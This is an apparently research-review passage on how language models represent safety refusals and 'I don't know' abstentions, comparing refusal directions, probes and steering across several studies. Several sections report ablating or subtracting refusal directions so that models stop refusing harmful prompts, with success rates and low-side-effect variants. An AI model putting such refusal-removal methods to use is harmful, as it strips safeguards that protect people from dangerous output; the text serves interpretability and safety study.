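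This limits how well a model can learn to abstain. The researchers trained Llama to decline 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. On new prompts, it declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. So it was no more likely to decline when it had a false association than when it had the right answer. Even after training on associated errors directly, the model declined only 33% of new ones.

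### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active on one group but not the other.

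Some features did this for all four types of entity. One was active on the real names "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the made-up names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The best ones appeared around the middle of the network.

The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, before any chat training, but the features also affected the chat model. When the researchers amplified the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they edited the model to stop it writing along that feature's direction, it declined far fewer. This suggests the model learns to recognise names from ordinary text, and chat training then connects this recognition to declining to answer.

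Amplifying the known-entity feature had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. When asked for the birth date of Wilson Brown, an invented player, the unmodified model replied that it had no access to real-time information, including personal details. With the feature amplified, it said he was a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

Amplifying the unknown-entity feature could also make the model refuse questions it could otherwise answer. Gemma normally answers that LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio, but with the feature amplified, it replied that it couldn't provide real-time information, "including personal details like birthplaces". A reader could take that for a privacy refusal, although the researchers had only amplified a signal of unfamiliarity.

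Amplifying the feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, including those that normally retrieve facts about it. The model may therefore have declined partly because it could no longer retrieve the fact. The interventions were larger than the activations they modified, and their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features had less influence on Gemma 2 2B's answers about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and amplifying the features shifted its answers only slightly.

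Ferrando and colleagues also looked at questions that a chat model answered rather than declined. One feature, active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown", separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.73. The model therefore had some signal that it might be wrong but answered anyway.

### Declining by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default. If the question concerns something familiar, such as which sport Michael Jordan plays, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers. An invented name, Michael Batkin, doesn't activate the "known answer" features, so the model declines.

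The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features for Batkin, and the model then claimed that he played chess. The model can also make up an answer without any intervention if a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one that he didn't write.

On this account, Claude abstains by default unless something familiar suppresses that default, so it doesn't need a positive signal of ignorance. A direction computed from unknown and known entities might therefore mostly represent familiarity, with the sign reversed, even if researchers label it "uncertainty".

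However, the account is incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

When Claude refuses a dangerous request, features for particular dangers activate more general features for harmful requests, and these trigger the refusal. The model therefore recognises an unfamiliar name and a dangerous request through different features, but both could still lead to the same decision to decline.

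### Safety refusals and abstentions in matched prompts

Son and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this. Their 213 sets of four prompts, like the one about phone numbers, cover 20 subjects, including forged documents, phishing, exams and medical advice. Only 20 of the sets concern personal data.

They used Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each as released and after further training to decline for both reasons. For each kind of refusal, they took the difference in mean activations between the refused prompts and their harmless variants. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 across the six models.

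The further training didn't create this overlap, since the cosine was slightly higher in the released models (0.71 to 0.79) than in the retrained ones (0.70 to 0.75). The researchers also found similar values in two newer models, and in one of these they found a cosine of 0.76 using a separate set of 125 matched examples. Itai and colleagues report a shared component in Qwen3-4B that also extends to ambiguous questions.

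The researchers then trained probes to separate refused prompts from their harmless variants and tested each probe on the other kind of refusal. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The results for the released models were:

| Model | Cosine between directions | Trained on safety, tested on knowledge | Trained on knowledge, tested on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 84.7% | 58.9% |
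| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 85.9% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.78 | 83.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 84.1% | 60.8% |

Across the original six models, results ranged from 80% to 86% in one direction and from 58% to 63% in the other. The retrained models gave much the same results. In all six original models, the safety probe was about as accurate on knowledge questions as on new safety questions.

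### Why the probes transfer mostly one way

The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, but how well a probe works can depend heavily on which kind of refusal it was trained on. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one representing declining and the other representing an invented name. Activations average (0, 0) for questions the model answers, (2, 0) for safety questions it refuses and (3, 3) for knowledge questions it refuses. The cosine between the two refusal directions is then 6/(2 × √18), or about 0.71.

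A simple probe scores each activation by taking its dot product with a learned direction, and sets its threshold halfway between the average scores for refused and answered questions. The safety probe uses the direction (2, 0), which gives refused safety questions a score of 4 and answered questions 0, so its threshold is 2. Refused knowledge questions score 6, so the probe correctly classifies them as refused.

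The knowledge probe uses (3, 3), so refused knowledge questions score 18 and the threshold is 9. Refused safety questions score only 6, so the probe classifies them as answered and is right just half the time.

Even so, the knowledge probe scores refused safety questions higher than answered ones (6 compared with 0). Its accuracy is only about 60% because its threshold is in the wrong place, so that figure doesn't mean that the knowledge direction has little to do with safety refusal. A measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as the one Cheang and colleagues used, would help to settle how closely the two are related.

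Son and colleagues say the difference arises because safety refusal relies more on the shared component. But their knowledge questions are mostly about fictional or nonexistent things, so the knowledge probe may have learned to detect invented names, which the safety questions don't contain. Questions about real but obscure people would help separate the two explanations.

### Commit, then specify

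Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to declining, through the shared component, and then specifies whether the reason is missing knowledge or a rule. To trace the second step, they took the part of the final layer's knowledge direction not shared with the safety direction and measured how far each layer's two refusal directions lay along it. In the retrained models, both values stayed near zero through most layers, then separated sharply in the last ones.

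Part of this result follows from the definition. Let *k* and *s* be the knowledge and safety directions at the final layer, both scaled to length 1. Their shared part is (*k* + *s*)/2, so the unshared parts are exact opposites:

*k* − (*k* + *s*)/2 = (*k* − *s*)/2

*s* − (*k* + *s*)/2 = −(*k* − *s*)/2

The two kinds of refusal must therefore fall on opposite sides at the final layer. Earlier layers may represent the same difference along other directions, which a direction from the final layer would miss. The researchers repeated the measurement with directions from other layers and still found the separation concentrated late in the network. That is better evidence, but probe transfer already differed in early layers, so the model must distinguish the two kinds of question well before the final layer.

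A model must detect the difference between a fictional character and the Library of Congress before it can decline to give a phone number for the first but answer for the second. "Specify" therefore makes more sense as preparing the explanation than as finding the reason.

The vocabulary evidence fits this interpretation. It comes from the logit lens, a method that applies the model's last step to an intermediate result to see which words it favours. In the retrained Llama, the shared direction favoured "sorry", "regret" and "currently", and suppressed "yes", "sure" and "certainly". The difference between the two directions favoured "based" and "presently" on the knowledge side, and "legal", "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side.

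The safety words clearly refer to rules. The knowledge words are weaker evidence, since "presently" means almost the same as "currently", which the shared direction favours. All these words come from the final layer, but the two refusal directions agree most between a quarter and halfway through the network, so the lens doesn't show what the shared component represents there. It might just be preparation for an apology, although that would be early for a model to select its words.

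Steering the retrained models with either refusal direction made them decline more of the harmless questions, with a large effect in Llama and a small one in Gemma. In the replies shown for one matched pair, adding only the unshared part of the knowledge direction led the model to explain its refusal more in terms of missing information, while adding only the unshared part of the safety direction led it to refer more to safety. This is some behavioural evidence that declining is separate from giving a reason, but it is little evidence about which comes first.

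### Impossible questions

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, got a very different result with questions that have no valid answer. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, and a Python command that checks the first character of a piece of text gives an error when applied to a number. Models sometimes answer such questions anyway, giving 0 for the cotangent or "True" for the command.

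The researchers compared impossible questions with similar valid ones in 11 models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They first removed the 100 main directions along which activations on valid questions varied, to reduce the influence of topic and format. They then computed the difference between the mean remaining activations for impossible and valid questions. This difference, the recognition direction, separated the two kinds of question with an average score of 0.94, so the models' activations carried information about impossibility before the models began to reply.

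The average cosine between the recognition direction and the safety-refusal direction was 0.087. That is 2 to 13 times what random directions would give, depending on the model and subject, but the two directions are still nearly perpendicular. The cosine was already low before chat training in five pairs of models, and in a sixth pair where the base model's refusal direction was only approximate.

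Removing the 100 directions affected the result. Without that step, the average cosine was 0.24 and the highest was 0.78. Du and Hu attribute most of the difference to features that valid questions share, such as topic and format. But recognition still worked well without the removal, with an average score of 0.91, so the low cosine after removal describes only the part they isolated of the signal that separates impossible questions from valid ones.

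Steering showed that the signal could affect replies. In Mistral 7B, adding the recognition direction made the model treat more valid questions as invalid, by 33 percentage points in mathematics and 35 in code compared with a random direction. Subtracting it made the model answer normally more of the questions it had previously flagged as invalid, by 38 and 44 points. Results in three other models were mixed, partly because strong steering often made their output break down.

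Du and Hu conclude that models answer impossible questions because of a "routing failure", meaning that the recognition signal exists but the safety-refusal pathway doesn't use it. They have strong evidence that the signal exists. The low cosine is weaker evidence that the pathway doesn't use it, because later layers can turn a signal along one direction into an effect along another. The Mistral results show that such a route exists in at least one model.

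It's also unclear why the safety-refusal pathway should be involved, because "undefined" is the correct answer to the cotangent question and a model that gives it isn't refusing. The researchers also computed a direction from impossible questions that the models flagged as invalid and ones that they answered anyway. Its cosine with the recognition direction averaged 0.40, but its cosine with the safety-refusal direction was only 0.08. The second figure is less surprising given that outright refusals were almost absent. The researchers found none in samples of 50 impossible questions.

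### How both results can hold

Recognising a reason to decline is different from committing to decline. Suppose an activation has three numbers, representing harm, the lack of an answer and commitment to declining. A harmful request that the model refuses adds (1, 0, 2) compared with its harmless variant. An unanswerable question that the model declines adds (0, 1, 2) compared with its answerable variant. The cosine similarity between these two changes is 0.8 because both include the same commitment to declining, even though the reasons for declining have nothing in common.

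If the model recognises an unanswerable question just as strongly but answers it anyway, the question adds only (0, 1, 0), and its cosine with the safety refusal falls from 0.8 to 0. The model and its recognition signal are the same in both cases. The cosine falls because, in the second set of questions, the model answers them instead of declining.

The two studies differ in how much their directions include a commitment to declining. Son and colleagues kept only the sets in which all six models declined both problem questions, so both of their directions include any such commitment. Du and Hu compared questions with and without valid answers, and the models almost never refused outright, so their recognition direction contains little of that commitment. Zhao and colleagues found a similar division between recognising harm and refusing.

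This also affects how to interpret Cristofano's uncertainty coefficient. If the uncertainty vector includes a commitment to declining, it would overlap with almost any refusal direction. The large coefficient in round 3 might then show only that the model was still declining, not that it was declining because it lacked knowledge.

### Recognising without declining

If recognition and commitment are separate, a model should sometimes recognise that a question has no answer and still answer it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe halfway through the network separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of its accuracy on the two groups). But the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

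Both figures need some caution. The answerable questions came from existing quiz collections, while the unanswerable ones were collected separately and included many subjective or hypothetical questions, so the probe may have partly detected this difference in style. Also, answering a subjective question isn't always a mistake.

The abstention figure also depends on labels from a small language model, and the experimenters checked only 15 examples by hand. By those labels, Llama abstained on 27% of the answerable questions, a slightly higher rate than on the unanswerable ones. Either its abstentions had almost nothing to do with whether a question was answerable, or many of the labels were wrong.

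A weak recognition signal doesn't seem to explain why Llama answered some unanswerable questions. On average, the signal was slightly stronger for those questions than for the ones it declined.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering show a smaller gap. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) tested two such models on questions with missing information, after training meant to improve abstention. A Qwen3 model detected the problem in 77.8% of cases but abstained in only 63.6%. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 64.7% and 52.7%. The models could notice that something was missing, continue reasoning and still give a definite answer.

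*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) measures the commitment more directly. It computes a score at the last token of the prompt, which is positive when the model leans towards answering and negative when it leans towards abstaining. The sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases on average, so the outcome was largely settled before the reply began.

Unanswerable questions consistently lowered this score, but on average 27% of them still fell on the answering side, ranging from 11% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. These models had some signal that the question was unanswerable but were still inclined to answer. Computing the same score for harmful requests would help show whether safety refusals depend on the same commitment.

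## What changing one kind of refusal does to the other

If safety refusal and abstention depend on the same commitment to declining, weakening one should weaken the other. Researchers tested this in 2026 by intervening on models' activations, and their results seem to conflict. One model kept abstaining after losing most of its safety refusals. In other models, changing one behaviour clearly changed the other.

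### Weakening safety refusal

Aaliyan computed a direction for each behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B and compared the two directions at every layer. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.049, about three times what random directions would give, and never rose above 0.183, so the two directions overlap only slightly.

Aaliyan then ablated the safety direction. In the strongest version of the test, safety refusals fell from 98% to 16%, while abstentions rose from 82% to 88%, a change that could be due to chance. If one direction controlled both behaviours, abstentions should have fallen sharply too. Aaliyan concludes that the two behaviours don't depend on the same dominant direction.

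In the reverse test, ablating the abstention direction only weakly affected abstention itself, so the test couldn't show what losing abstention does to safety refusal. A probe still separated the two groups of abstention prompts perfectly on new examples. The activations therefore contain the distinction, but the model doesn't seem to rely on that one direction to abstain.

Itai and colleagues got a different result in Qwen3-4B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. They computed a harm direction from 64 matched pairs of prompts and subtracted it while the model answered other kinds of question. One question was who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, which has no such character. The unmodified model wrote that it didn't recall anyone by that name. With the harm direction subtracted, it wrote that Susie Trenton was a main character and was played by Emily Lacey,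 an actress it had made up. Interventions on the harm direction also changed abstention rates across the missing-knowledge and ambiguous test questions.

The two studies used different interventions as well as different models and prompts. Ablation sets a signal to zero, while subtraction can push it below zero. Suppose a model declines when its safety and uncertainty signals add up to more than 5, as in the earlier threshold example. A question about an invented character gives 0 for safety and 6 for uncertainty, so the model declines. Ablating the safety direction changes nothing because the safety signal is already 0. Subtracting 3 along that direction lowers the safety signal to -3 and the total to 3, so the model makes up an answer.

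Both results could therefore hold in the same model. Aaliyan's ablation suggests that abstention in Llama doesn't normally depend on the safety signal, while Itai and colleagues' subtraction shows that forcing that signal down can still stop abstention in Qwen.

### Weakening abstention

Lim and colleagues used only harmless questions to find an abstention direction strong enough for the reverse test. They had three collections: questions about passages that don't contain the answer, maths problems with no solution, and questions with false premises. For each collection, they took the difference in means between unanswerable and answerable questions. They then found the single direction that best fits all three differences, which is almost identical to their average.

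That direction accounts for 55% to 67% of the three differences' total squared length, after scaling each to length 1. If the three were perpendicular, the best single direction would account for 33%. The three kinds of unanswerable question therefore have much in common, but each also has a large component of its own.

The direction does control abstention. Adding it made three models abstain on 78% to 100% of questions they had previously answered, compared with at most 13% for a random direction of the same size. Subtracting it on questions where the models had always abstained cut the abstention rate to between 10% and 22%, compared with 58% to 80% for the random direction.

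Lim and colleagues then subtracted the direction while giving the models 100 harmful prompts. They did the same in two older models. The table shows the share of prompts that each model did not refuse:

| Model | Unmodified | Random direction | Abstention direction subtracted | Same, without its overlap with the safety direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 7% | 88% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1% | 1% | 72% | 40% |
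| Gemma 3 12B | 4% | 9% | 100% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5% | 11% | 97% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 3% | 89% | 43% |

A reply that doesn't refuse isn't always harmful. Nearly all non-refusals from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 contained harmful content, but only half of Qwen3.5's did, because Qwen3.5 often reinterpreted the request as something innocent.

The random direction is a useful control because it disturbed abstention quite a lot but left safety refusal almost unchanged, which shows that not every push of this size breaks safety refusal. But the researchers tried only one random direction per model, and they didn't try a direction for an ordinary subject, which would be a harder test. The push also garbled about a tenth of Llama's replies, and the table doesn't count these as non-refusals.

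The last column shows a test of whether the effect comes from overlap between the two directions. If their cosine is *c*, a push of 1 along the abstention direction includes a push of *c* along the safety direction. Lim and colleagues removed that part and scaled the rest back to full length, which gives a direction whose cosine with the original is √(1 − *c*²). In Llama, *c* was 0.25 and the cosine with the original was 0.97, so it isn't surprising that the result hardly changed. In Gemma 3, *c* was 0.68 and the cosine with the original was 0.73, so the test changed the direction much more.

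The size of the overlap doesn't fully explain the effect of removing it. In Gemma 2, *c* was only 0.30, yet removing the overlap halved the non-refusals. In Tulu 3, which is built on the same base model as Llama 3.1, *c* was similar at 0.32, but non-refusals fell only from 91% to 79%.

The researchers also did the reverse, removing the overlap with abstention from the safety direction. In every model, subtracting what remained reduced refusals less than subtracting the full direction. In Gemma 3, non-refusals fell from 76% to 24%, so much of the safety direction's effect in that model seems to come from its overlap with abstention.

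Itai and colleagues found that such effects can be mostly one-way. They computed a third direction, for ambiguity, using questions like the one about *Casino Royale*. Intervening on the harm direction changed how often Qwen abstained on ambiguous questions, but intervening on the ambiguity direction didn't change how often it refused harmful requests. The ambiguity direction did affect how the model answered questions about missing knowledge. When the researchers subtracted it, the model named an author for the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country.

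The cosine is symmetric, so it can't explain the one-way effect. More likely, some decisions to decline are harder to reverse than others. The unmodified model refused every harmful test prompt, so those prompts may lie well past its threshold for declining, while ambiguous questions may lie close to it. The same intervention could then reverse an abstention but not a safety refusal. The ambiguity direction may also be less accurate, because activations on ambiguous and clear questions overlapped much more than those on harmful and harmless requests did.

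These experiments covered only two small models, and the automated judge recorded whether the model abstained, not whether its answers were correct. Random directions had no clear effect, but that control was run only once.

### Abstention or withholding in general

An abstention direction built from unanswerable questions might represent missing information, or not answering for any reason. To see how it differs from the safety direction, Lim and colleagues looked at the wording of replies to harmless trivia questions. When they added the abstention direction, 87% to 96% of the replies that withheld an answer mentioned something like missing information, uncertainty or a false premise. When they added the safety direction, 96% to 100% of such replies used what the researchers classed as safety language.

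The second figure is less informative than it looks because the list of safety phrases includes "I'm sorry", "I can't provide" and "as an AI", none of which mentions harm. So Llama's reply to the question about Cleopatra, "I can't provide information on that," would count as safety language.

The classifier checked for safety phrases before anything else and found them in at most 9% of replies under abstention steering, so the abstention direction rarely produced stock refusals. This makes it less likely that subtracting the direction stops safety refusals merely by making openings like "I can't" less probable.

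The direction also affects prompts that involve no missing knowledge. The researchers added it while giving the models 50 conversational openers. Llama normally answered "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that it was just there to help. With the direction added, it replied that there was no prior conversation or context. Abstentions on the openers rose from 14% to 90% in Llama, from 8% to 64% in Qwen3.5 and from 8% to 86% in Gemma 3.

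Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may represent withholding in general. If so, subtracting it would make a model answer more requests of every kind, including harmful ones. That would still connect abstention to safety refusal, but it wouldn't show that safety refusal depends on uncertainty.

### Training one kind of refusal

Steering can force activations into states that no prompt would produce. Researchers can also change one behaviour through training and measure the other, as Son and colleagues did while preparing their models. After they trained Llama 3 8B to decline questions beyond its knowledge, it refused 59.6% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 26.4%. The rate rose from 35% to 55% in Qwen2.5 but fell from 83% to 69% in Gemma 2.

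Training on safety data also affected abstention. The data were meant to reduce needless refusals, which fell from 26.4% to 12.4% in Llama. But Llama also declined more ordinary trivia questions, up from 17% to 32%, and its correct answers fell from 63% to 49%. The other two models also declined more trivia questions.

These side effects could come from general damage to the model rather than a link between the two kinds of refusal. The training on missing knowledge also cut Llama's score on school maths problems from 65.5% to 42.3%. Son and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on unrelated data, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

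Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, changed abstention with much less disruption. They trained Qwen3 models on a single problem that asks for the cost of a payphone call but leaves out the initial rate. The training taught each model to behave as it already did when told it could abstain. In Qwen3-4B, correct abstentions on unanswerable questions rose from 47% to 86%, and refusals of harmful prompts rose from 93.8% to 98.4%. The change to the model's weights was nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.03) to the change that training on safety refusal would make.

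This doesn't contradict Lim and colleagues, who found that safety refusal suffered when they weakened abstention, because Li and Gu strengthened it. Refusal rates were also close to their maximum before Li and Gu's training, so they could not have risen much even if the training had strengthened a shared tendency to decline. Such a tendency would be easier to detect in needless refusals of harmless requests. A closer test would train a model to abstain less and then give it harmful prompts.

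Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments are closer to that case, because steering Llama 3 8B away from false answers also weakened its safety refusals.

### Why the measured overlaps differ

Published cosines between safety-refusal and abstention directions range from slightly below zero to 0.79:

| Study and models | Reason for abstaining | Layer used | Cosine with safety refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
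| Aaliyan: Llama 3.1 8B | Missing knowledge | All layers | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |
| Aaliyan: Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Missing knowledge | Best layer for safety refusal | −0.04, 0.12 |
| Du and Hu: 11 models, main shared features of valid questions removed | No valid answer | One per model and subject | 0.09 on average |
| Du and Hu: same models, nothing removed | No valid answer | One per model and subject | 0.24 on average |
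| Itai and colleagues: Qwen3-4B | Ambiguity | Most effective for each direction | 0.09 |
| Itai and colleagues: Qwen3-4B | Missing knowledge | Most effective for each direction | 0.19 |
| Lim and colleagues: three main models | Three kinds of unanswerable question | Best layer for inducing abstention | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Son and colleagues: six models | Fictional or unsupported subjects | Layer with the highest cosine | 0.70 to 0.79 |

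Differences between models can't be the main reason the results vary, because three of the studies measured the same model, Gemma 2 9B, and got 0.12, 0.30 and 0.71. The model does matter within a single study. Lim and colleagues used the same prompts throughout and found 0.25 in Llama 3.1 and 0.68 in Gemma 3.

The choice of layer explains some of the spread in cosines. Son and colleagues report the layer where the two directions agree most, which tends to give a higher cosine. Itai and colleagues compare directions from different layers, which may lower theirs. But Aaliyan checked every layer of Llama 3.1 and found a highest cosine of only 0.18, while Lim and colleagues found 0.25 in the same model, so the prompts must also make a difference.

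Matching the prompts doesn't settle the matter either, because Itai et al. and Son et al. both used matched prompts but got very different cosines. Son et al. matched theirs more closely, though, often changing only whose phone number the user wants, while Itai et al.'s prompts about picking a lock and planning meals still differ in subject.

Matching prompts closely with their harmless variants can also create overlap between the two directions. If the harmless variants replace both the fictional character and the private neighbour with public institutions, both directions will include the difference between a person and an institution. Son and colleagues checked that their shared templates didn't explain the similarity between the two kinds of declined prompt. That check compares whole activations, so it doesn't rule out a common element in the differences between declined prompts and their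 harmless variants.

The remaining explanation is that the contrasts used to compute the directions isolate different things. The earlier comparison of Son and colleagues with Du and Hu suggested that directions may overlap more when both include a commitment to declining. Joad and colleagues also found that the cosine between refusal directions depends heavily on which refused and answered prompts are used to compute them.

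Aaliyan's result is harder to explain this way, because Llama abstained on 82% of the test questions meant to make it abstain. In the earlier example, a safety refusal added (1, 0, 2) to the activation and an abstention added (0, 1, 2), where the third number is the commitment. The cosine between them was 0.8. If the model abstains only 82% of the time, the abstention's average commitment falls from 2 to 1.64, but the cosine falls only to 0.76.

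Differences in subject could account for the rest. Suppose the harmful and harmless prompts also differ by 4 along one subject axis, and the unanswerable and answerable prompts differ by 4 along another. The directions become (1, 0, 2, 4, 0) and (0, 1, 1.64, 0, 4), and their cosine drops to 0.16, although the commitment hasn't changed. Loose matching and incomplete abstention can therefore both lower the cosine, and Son and colleagues' prompts avoid both.

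To separate these causes, a researcher could give a single model closely matched prompts, divide the unanswerable questions into those it declined and those it answered, and compute a direction from each group at every layer. If only the declined group's direction had a high cosine similarity with the safety-refusal direction, the overlap would come mainly from the commitment to declining.

### From distinct directions to independent behaviours

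It is tempting to infer from a low cosine that developers can change one kind of refusal without affecting the other. That inference needs four premises:

1. Safety refusal and abstention have different directions.
2. Each direction captures everything in the activations that controls its behaviour.
3. Changing the activation along one direction doesn't change the other signal in later layers.
4. The model uses each signal only for its own behaviour.

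The first premise is true in every study, since even a cosine of 0.79 means an angle of about 38 degrees. But different directions can still overlap, and when they do, a change along one is also partly a change along the other.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control safety refusal, and Joad and colleagues could make a model refuse by steering it along any of 11 directions. An abstention direction can therefore be nearly perpendicular to the usual safety direction and still overlap with another direction that controls safety refusal.

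The third premise fails in Gemma 2 2B, where Wollschläger and colleagues identified two perpendicular refusal directions and ablating one weakened the other. The fourth premise fails whenever a later layer adds several signals together before the model declines, as in the threshold example. No experiment here directly tests whether this happens with safety refusal and abstention.

Lim and colleagues' result in Llama 3.1 shows that these gaps occur in practice. They removed the abstention direction's overlap with the safety direction, making the two exactly perpendicular. Subtracting the abstention direction then left the safety component unchanged at the layer where they intervened, yet the model failed to refuse 87% of harmful prompts. At least one of the last three premises must therefore be false in that model.

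Measuring the safety component in later layers during the same intervention would narrow this down. If the component fell, the third premise would be false. If it stayed the same and the model still answered, then either the safety direction is incomplete or the decision to refuse also depends on the abstention signal.

Aaliyan's conclusion still holds, because it is only that the two behaviours don't share one dominant direction. The ablation also gives some evidence of independence, but only for removing safety refusal in one model, so it doesn't show that weakening abstention is safe. A developer who edits a model to answer "I don't know" less often should also check its replies to harmful requests, even if every example used for the edit was harmless.

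## What removing refusal does to honesty, confidence and skill

Many people edit open models to stop them from refusing, and the edited models often change in other ways too. Researchers offer two explanations for these off-target effects.

On one account, ablating the refusal direction also damages a model's grammar, logic and coding because the direction contains traces of them. If so, removing these unrelated concepts from the direction before ablating it should prevent the damage.

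On the other account, some of the damage comes from real coupling between refusal and other behaviors. Interventions by Lim and colleagues and by Itai and colleagues suggest that a model may use some of the same machinery to refuse a harmful request and to decline to name the author of an invented novel. Removing refusal would then make the model less likely to say it doesn't know, even if the refusal direction were cleanly isolated.

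If the side effects come from an impure direction, they should shrink as the direction gets cleaner, even when the model no longer refuses anything. But if they come from coupling between refusal and other behaviour, some should persist, mainly in responses that resemble refusal, such as rejecting a false premise or saying that nobody knows.

### The evidence for an impure direction

Cristofano makes the main case that the refusal direction is mixed with other concepts. The study used two measures in five models to compare standard ablation with a version that first removes ability and style concepts from the direction.

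The first is drift, or how far an edit moves the model's probabilities for the next token. Cristofano measured it on passages of Wikipedia text with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all tokens *t* of *p*ₑ(*t*) × ln(*p*ₑ(*t*) / *p*ₒ(*t*))

Here *p*ₑ is a token's probability in the edited model and *p*ₒ is its probability in the original. The KL is 0 if the edit leaves every probability unchanged. A KL of 2.088 means that the tokens the edited model produces are, on a geometric average, about eight times as probable as they were in the original. A KL of 0.044 means they are about 4.5% more probable.

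| Model | Refusals left, standard | Refusals left, cleaned | Drift, standard | Drift, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0% | 0% | 0.622 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 0% | 2.088 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 2% | 1.337 | 0.016 |
| Ministral-3B | 0% | 2% | 0.097 | 0.018 |
| Ministral-14B | 12% | 0% | 0.723 | 0.026 |

In Qwen3-VL-4B, standard and cleaned ablation both stopped every refusal, but cleaned ablation caused 47 times less drift in the model's predictions on ordinary text. This is good evidence that a model can stop refusing without those predictions changing much. Ministral-3B is an exception to the general pattern because standard ablation caused little drift there.

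It is less clear whether cleaning the direction reduced the drift. Cristofano's procedure also works in rounds and adjusts the strength of each edit, and the paper includes no test that combines both with the raw direction. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the raw direction had a cosine of about −0.22 with logic and 0.18 with coding. If those two concepts were perpendicular and Cristofano had removed nothing else, the cleaned direction would have a cosine of √(1 − 0.22² − 0.18²), or about 0.96, with the raw one. Such a small rotation seems unlikely to reduce drift from 0.622 to 0.018 by itself, although the other concepts may have overlapped more with the raw direction.

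The second measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Cristofano measured it on 1,000 school maths problems and 1,000 programming problems. After the cleaned removal, perplexity on code fell in all five models. Perplexity on maths fell in three and rose by at most 0.04 in the other two.

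From these figures, the edit seems to have done no great harm to either skill, but the paper gives no matching figures for standard ablation, so we can't tell whether cleaning protected them. Some of the changes are also fairly large. In Ministral-3B, perplexity on code fell by 5%, from 21.5 to 20.4, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.3%. The fall means that the model got better at predicting written solutions, which is easier than producing them. Cristofano acknowledges that neither measure can replace tests of behaviour.

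The choice of which concepts to protect matters even more for honesty. Cristofano protected abilities such as logic and coding but treated uncertainty as a target, so the cleaned refusal direction keeps whatever it shares with uncertainty, and the edit suppresses that shared part too. Even if the method worked perfectly, it might make a model less willing to say that it doesn't know.

### How low drift can hide a changed answer

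Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 55% and "Yes" 45%, and an edit reverses the two. The model's preferred answer has changed, but the drift is small:

0.45 × ln(0.45/0.55) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.02

That is less than half the drift Cristofano reports for the cleaned edit of Qwen3-VL-4B. The probabilities a model assigns to a popular belief and to the truth are often this close, so small shifts can change many answers.

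Averaging can also hide larger shifts. If an edit causes a drift of 2 on one passage in a hundred and none on the rest, the average is again 0.02. Wikipedia text contains few questions likely to lead a model to make something up, so the sample may include none.

Cristofano also measured drift only at the first token. "The composer is unknown" and "The composer was Mozart" begin with the same two words, so the probabilities for the first token could stay the same while the rest of the answer changes from true to false.

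### Truthful answers after a careful removal

Arditi and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction left most benchmark scores almost unchanged but consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA. The score fell from 61.8% to 59.5% in Llama 3 70B and from 55.4% to 51.9% in Yi 34B. Wollschläger and colleagues reduced this loss by about 40% with a direction optimised for fewer side effects, so part of the loss seems to occur because the original direction affects more than refusal.

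A 2026 experiment on Qwen3.5 27B tested how much it helps to choose the refusal direction carefully. The original model scored 58.4% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Removing a direction chosen by rule of thumb lowered the score to 51.3%, and removing one selected from many candidates, as Arditi and colleagues had done, lowered it to 52.2%.

The experimenter expected crudeness to account for about three quarters of the loss, but it accounted for only about an eighth. The careful version's slightly better score didn't come from leaving more refusals in place, since it refused none of 39 harmful prompts, while the crude version refused seven.

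This counts against the idea that any competent removal is harmless. It doesn't refute Cristofano, whose method subtracts concepts from one direction instead of choosing the best of many raw directions. Nobody appears to have published TruthfulQA scores for models edited with Cristofano's method, although that would be the most direct test.

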